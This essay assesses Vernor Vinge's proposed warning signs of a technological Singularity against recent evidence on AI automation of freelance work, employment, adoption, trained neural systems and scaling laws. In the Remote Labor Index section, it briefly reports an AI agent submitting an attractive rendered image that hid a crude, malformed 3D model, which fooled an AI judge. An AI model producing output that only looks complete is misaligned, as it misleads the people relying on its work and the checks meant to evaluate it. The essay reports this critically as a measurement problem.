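In a talk to the computing association USENIX, Vinge (2005) offered some defences against foolish futurology. The first was "Don't buy a trend extrapolation, however sophisticated", and the second was not to buy any single grand projection. He recommended working out several credible futures and their early symptoms, then watching for those symptoms. People could also prepare to take advantage of a good future or try to prevent a bad one. He cited planners who had used this method on oil prices, and admitted that it would not cover every possible surprise.

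He then described four futures.

| Scenario | What happens to hardware | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| The Machines Stop | Exponential growth, then collapse | Society depends on very similar chips, and they fail together |
| Legacy Software Forever | Growth levels off | Programmers dig through old code or reinvent it |
| The Technological Singularity | Growth lasts long enough | People create their successors |
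| Ubiquitous Law Enforcement | Growth lasts at least a few more years | Malignant software lets the authorities enforce laws everywhere |

Vinge thought the Singularity was the most likely of these scenarios, excluding the disasters. His 2007 talk explored the second scenario, in which the software never works well enough. He called its early years the "Age of Failed Dreams" and pictured elderly enthusiasts in 2040 asking where the Singularity was. He described three long-term futures that could follow. Nuclear powers might threaten each other with destruction again, a smaller population might settle into a prosperous golden age much like Stent's, or civilisation might repeatedly collapse and recover. He found repeated collapse and recovery much more plausible than the golden age.

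This method is hard to reconcile with the 1993 forecast, which extended a hardware trend to a date. In the 2008 essay, Vinge warned that anyone who uses trends for outright forecasting is asking for embarrassment, yet he kept his own date. He treated better hardware as an enabling trend, which makes the Singularity possible but doesn't guarantee it. That is a reasonable defence of 2005 as the early limit, because nobody could expect the event before the hardware was ready. It does not support 2030 as the late limit, because we can't tell from the hardware how long people will take to find the right software.

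His ranking of the possibilities changed too. In the mailing-list debate, which survives in a selection of posts by Finney and colleagues, Vinge gave his betting odds as of September 1998, though he called betting foolish. He thought a very hard takeoff from networks of tiny embedded computers was most likely. His second most likely outcome was no Singularity at all, because people would fail to get beyond software engineering. Amplified human intelligence tied for third with a superorganism made of humanity and its networks. He did not list artificial intelligence as such, the route that has since advanced fastest.

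A symptom is useful only if it is much more likely in one future than in the others. Suppose someone gives the Singularity a 50 percent chance of happening. If a symptom would appear in 90 percent of futures with a Singularity and 80 percent of those without one, seeing it raises the probability of a Singularity only to 53 percent. If the symptom would appear in just 20 percent of futures without a Singularity, the probability rises to 82 percent.

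The method also works best for a slow transition. Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge’s Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum* quotes a passage in which Vinge imagines researchers trying variations of a general theory until one experiment works and transforms the world within hours. He based this partly on how fast malicious software can spread. In such a case the earlier symptoms could be faint or absent, so not seeing them would offer little reassurance.

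### Automation of higher-level jobs

In 1993, Vinge expected machines to take over increasingly high-level work, leaving the truly productive jobs to a shrinking elite. He later borrowed an image from Hanson, in which the tasks only humans can do were once a continent and had become an archipelago by the end of the 1990s. Vinge asked whether any such tasks would remain.

The Remote Labor Index is one of the most direct tests of this. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges compare each result with what a paid professional delivered for the same brief, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good. The index has 240 projects, which took professionals more than 6,000 hours in total, or about 25 hours each, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* results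 page.

The best agent scored 2.5 percent in October 2025. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The rise is not due to better models alone, because for the July tests the Center also gave the agents more professional software and added a second agent to criticise each draft.

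Some of the work in the July tests still fell far short. One brief asked for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 made a good-looking picture with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was crude and malformed. When the researchers tried replacing the human judges with an AI judge, it gave GPT-5.5 17.9 percent, almost three times the human figure. To catch a fake like this, a judge has to open the file in the right program and inspect it, and AI systems were still poor at that.

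A high score would not mean that AI could replace whole professions. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) point out that the projects are well defined and mostly self-contained, whereas much of a professional's job is working out what needs doing. Epoch AI's tests of models on its own work include more of that context. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found that the leading models earned 65 percent of the available marks on tasks such as graphic design and planning research.

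Vinge's first sign is therefore partly met. AI can now do many projects that skilled people do for a living, but it cannot yet do most of their jobs from start to finish. On its own, the sign does not clearly distinguish an approaching singularity from ordinary progress, which also automates skilled work. Vinge counted the mathematics and design programs of 1993 as examples of such automation. The rise from 2.5 to 41.3 percent in about thirteen months is harder to explain as ordinary progress.

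The tasks that AI still fails at are also scattered. In the July tests, AI agents were no less successful on projects that take people longer, so METR's time horizons do not describe this kind of work well. Agents finished some work in minutes that would take a person hours, yet failed at jobs that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music or testing a real-time game by playing it. A rising average therefore does not show when AI will be able to do the last of these tasks.

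### Lasting unemployment

In 1998, Vinge specified that unemployment should count as technological only if it was persistent and "not just job slots moving to new sectors".

So far, "moving" better describes what has happened to freelancers. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found that demand was shifting and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and took more hours. But job postings do not show what happened to people whose kind of work disappeared, and freelancers are a small part of the workforce.

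Output per hour gives an indirect check on whether AI is replacing human work across the economy. If AI had replaced a tenth of all working hours in the past year without reducing output, output per hour would have risen by 11 percent. In the United States, it rose by 2.1 percent. Employees' record-low share of national income is more consistent with replacement, but it has other possible causes.

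Persistent unemployment from automation has not appeared across the economy, though a few occupations could suffer badly without moving the economy-wide averages. This warning sign would be strong evidence if it appeared, because in earlier waves of automation most displaced workers or their children eventually found other work. But showing that the unemployment was persistent would take years, so people could confirm the sign only late.

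Vinge added a related sign that might come sooner, an end to shortages of scientists and engineers at the most effective research organisations. AI agents have relieved the shortage only for some kinds of work, since companies still need people to choose problems and judge results.

### Faster spread of ideas

When Vinge began writing, it seemed easy to think of ideas that would take decades to reach the general public. By 1993 the delay seemed more like eighteen months. He admitted that the cause might be his own imagination failing with age, but he saw the same effect in others.

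Products spread faster now. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that close to 53 percent of the population used generative AI within three years of its mass-market release, a faster uptake than that of personal computers or the internet. But computers were expensive and the internet required new connections, while anyone who already had both could open a chatbot in a browser. Each new network makes the next product easier to distribute, so adoption can speed up whether or not superhuman minds are coming.

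Using a product is also different from accepting a radical idea. Vinge predicted that the idea of the Singularity would grow more prominent until it became commonplace, and that idea is a fair test case. He raised it on a panel in 1982. *IEEE Spectrum* gave it a special report 26 years later, in which Gordon Moore, after whom Moore's law is named, and the psychologist Steven Pinker both rejected it. Acceptance has therefore taken much longer than eighteen months. The evidence for this sign is ambiguous, and even a clear result would mean little because the sign fits ordinary progress so well.

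### Systems that people train instead of design

Vinge thought the most important symptom of an approaching Singularity would be a change in how people make large systems. He thought the Singularity was probably coming if programmers began to get results from very powerful hardware by unpredictable, biological methods, but he would bet on failure if they kept treating their work as engineering, with predictable methods. He wrote in 1998 that animal terms might be the best way to describe the most powerful systems in ten or fifteen years. In his USENIX talk, he suggested that programming could become an exercise in evolution, embryology, teaching or sociology.

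This was a good prediction. In 2012, within the period he gave, a neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and the method soon became dominant in the field. Developers of today's language models choose the overall design and the training material, but the training process sets the billions of numbers that determine what the model does, and nobody fully understands those numbers. Vinge also foresaw that such software would use enormous amounts of computing and that the waste would be hard to locate.

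He anticipated the objection that nobody would trust an unpredictable system with human lives. He thought the biological approach would be more reliable for a large enough system. He also noted that people had long relied on animals in life-or-death situations, and gave the example of Lassie, the heroic collie of film and television.

The sign has been met, though Vinge did not describe trained models writing large amounts of ordinary program code, which keeps the older kind of software growing alongside the new. This sign is also a better test than the others, because software engineering could easily have remained the only way to build powerful systems. It shows that people escaped the failure Vinge feared most in 1998, but not how far trained systems will improve, since they could reach a limit of their own.

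### Levelling hardware and failed projects

Vinge expected that if the Singularity was not going to happen, hardware performance would start levelling off in the early 2000s as chip design became too complex. Processor clock speeds, which had risen for decades, did stall at around 4 billion cycles per second in the mid-2000s. But the cause was heat, and chip makers kept adding transistors and used them to do more calculations at once. Neural networks turned out to be well suited to such chips.

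In his September 2005 talk, Vinge gave another symptom of failure, that demand for hardware would not keep up with Moore's law. The opposite happened in 2025, when worldwide corporate investment in AI more than doubled, according to Stanford HAI. Buyers may not profit from the hardware, but a lack of customers has not yet given manufacturers a reason to slow down. Vinge's warning sign of hardware levelling off has not appeared, except in clock speeds.

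Failed software projects are much weaker evidence. Vinge expected failures so deep that no amount of money could disguise them. In the year of his USENIX talk, the FBI abandoned a case-management system that had cost about $170 million, but AI still advanced rapidly over the next two decades. Vinge had conceded in 1998 that some failures like this would happen even on the way to the Singularity, so only a rising failure rate would distinguish a future with the Singularity from one without it.

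Some evidence counts against a rising rate. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* describes a demonstration in which more than 1,000 AI agents spent eight days building a working prototype of an operating system, with drivers, storage and an installer. Coordinating so many contributors on one program is close to what Vinge thought people might never manage. The sign remains ambiguous, though, because a prototype does not have to run for years on millions of machines, and a company chooses which successes to demonstrate.

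### Murphy's Counterpoint

Vinge gave his main reason for expecting failure a half-joking name, Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's law. It holds that the greatest possible effectiveness of a software system rises only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of its hardware:

effectiveness = k × log(hardware)

where k is a constant. Each doubling of hardware then adds the same fixed amount. Making hardware a thousand times better takes about ten doublings and adds ten such steps, and the next thousandfold improvement adds only ten more. If hardware grows exponentially, software improves by equal steps and never accelerates.

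Research on AI scaling has found something similar. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) found that a language model's average prediction error falls by about 11 percent for each tenfold increase in the computing used to train it, so halving the error takes a millionfold increase. The Epoch Capabilities Index fits Vinge's formula even better, since it rises by about 4.5 points with each doubling of algorithmic efficiency, which has roughly the same effect as doubling the hardware.

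Vinge never claimed that the Counterpoint was a true principle, and he called his own statement of it "a bungle" because he had not said how to measure effectiveness. Whether the Counterpoint holds depends on the measure. METR's time horizons have grown exponentially along with computing power, so by that measure software has done far better than it allows.

The productivity of people who use AI is closer to what Vinge had in mind. The fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported came with a rise of 16 points on the index, or about three and a half doublings. If each doubling multiplies productivity by the same factor, the factor is about 1.5, and ten doublings would make people nearly 50 times as productive. If each doubling adds the same amount, as the Counterpoint requires, ten would make them only about nine times as productive. A comparison of two models fits both curves equally well,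 and distinguishing the curves would require productivity measurements for several more generations of models.
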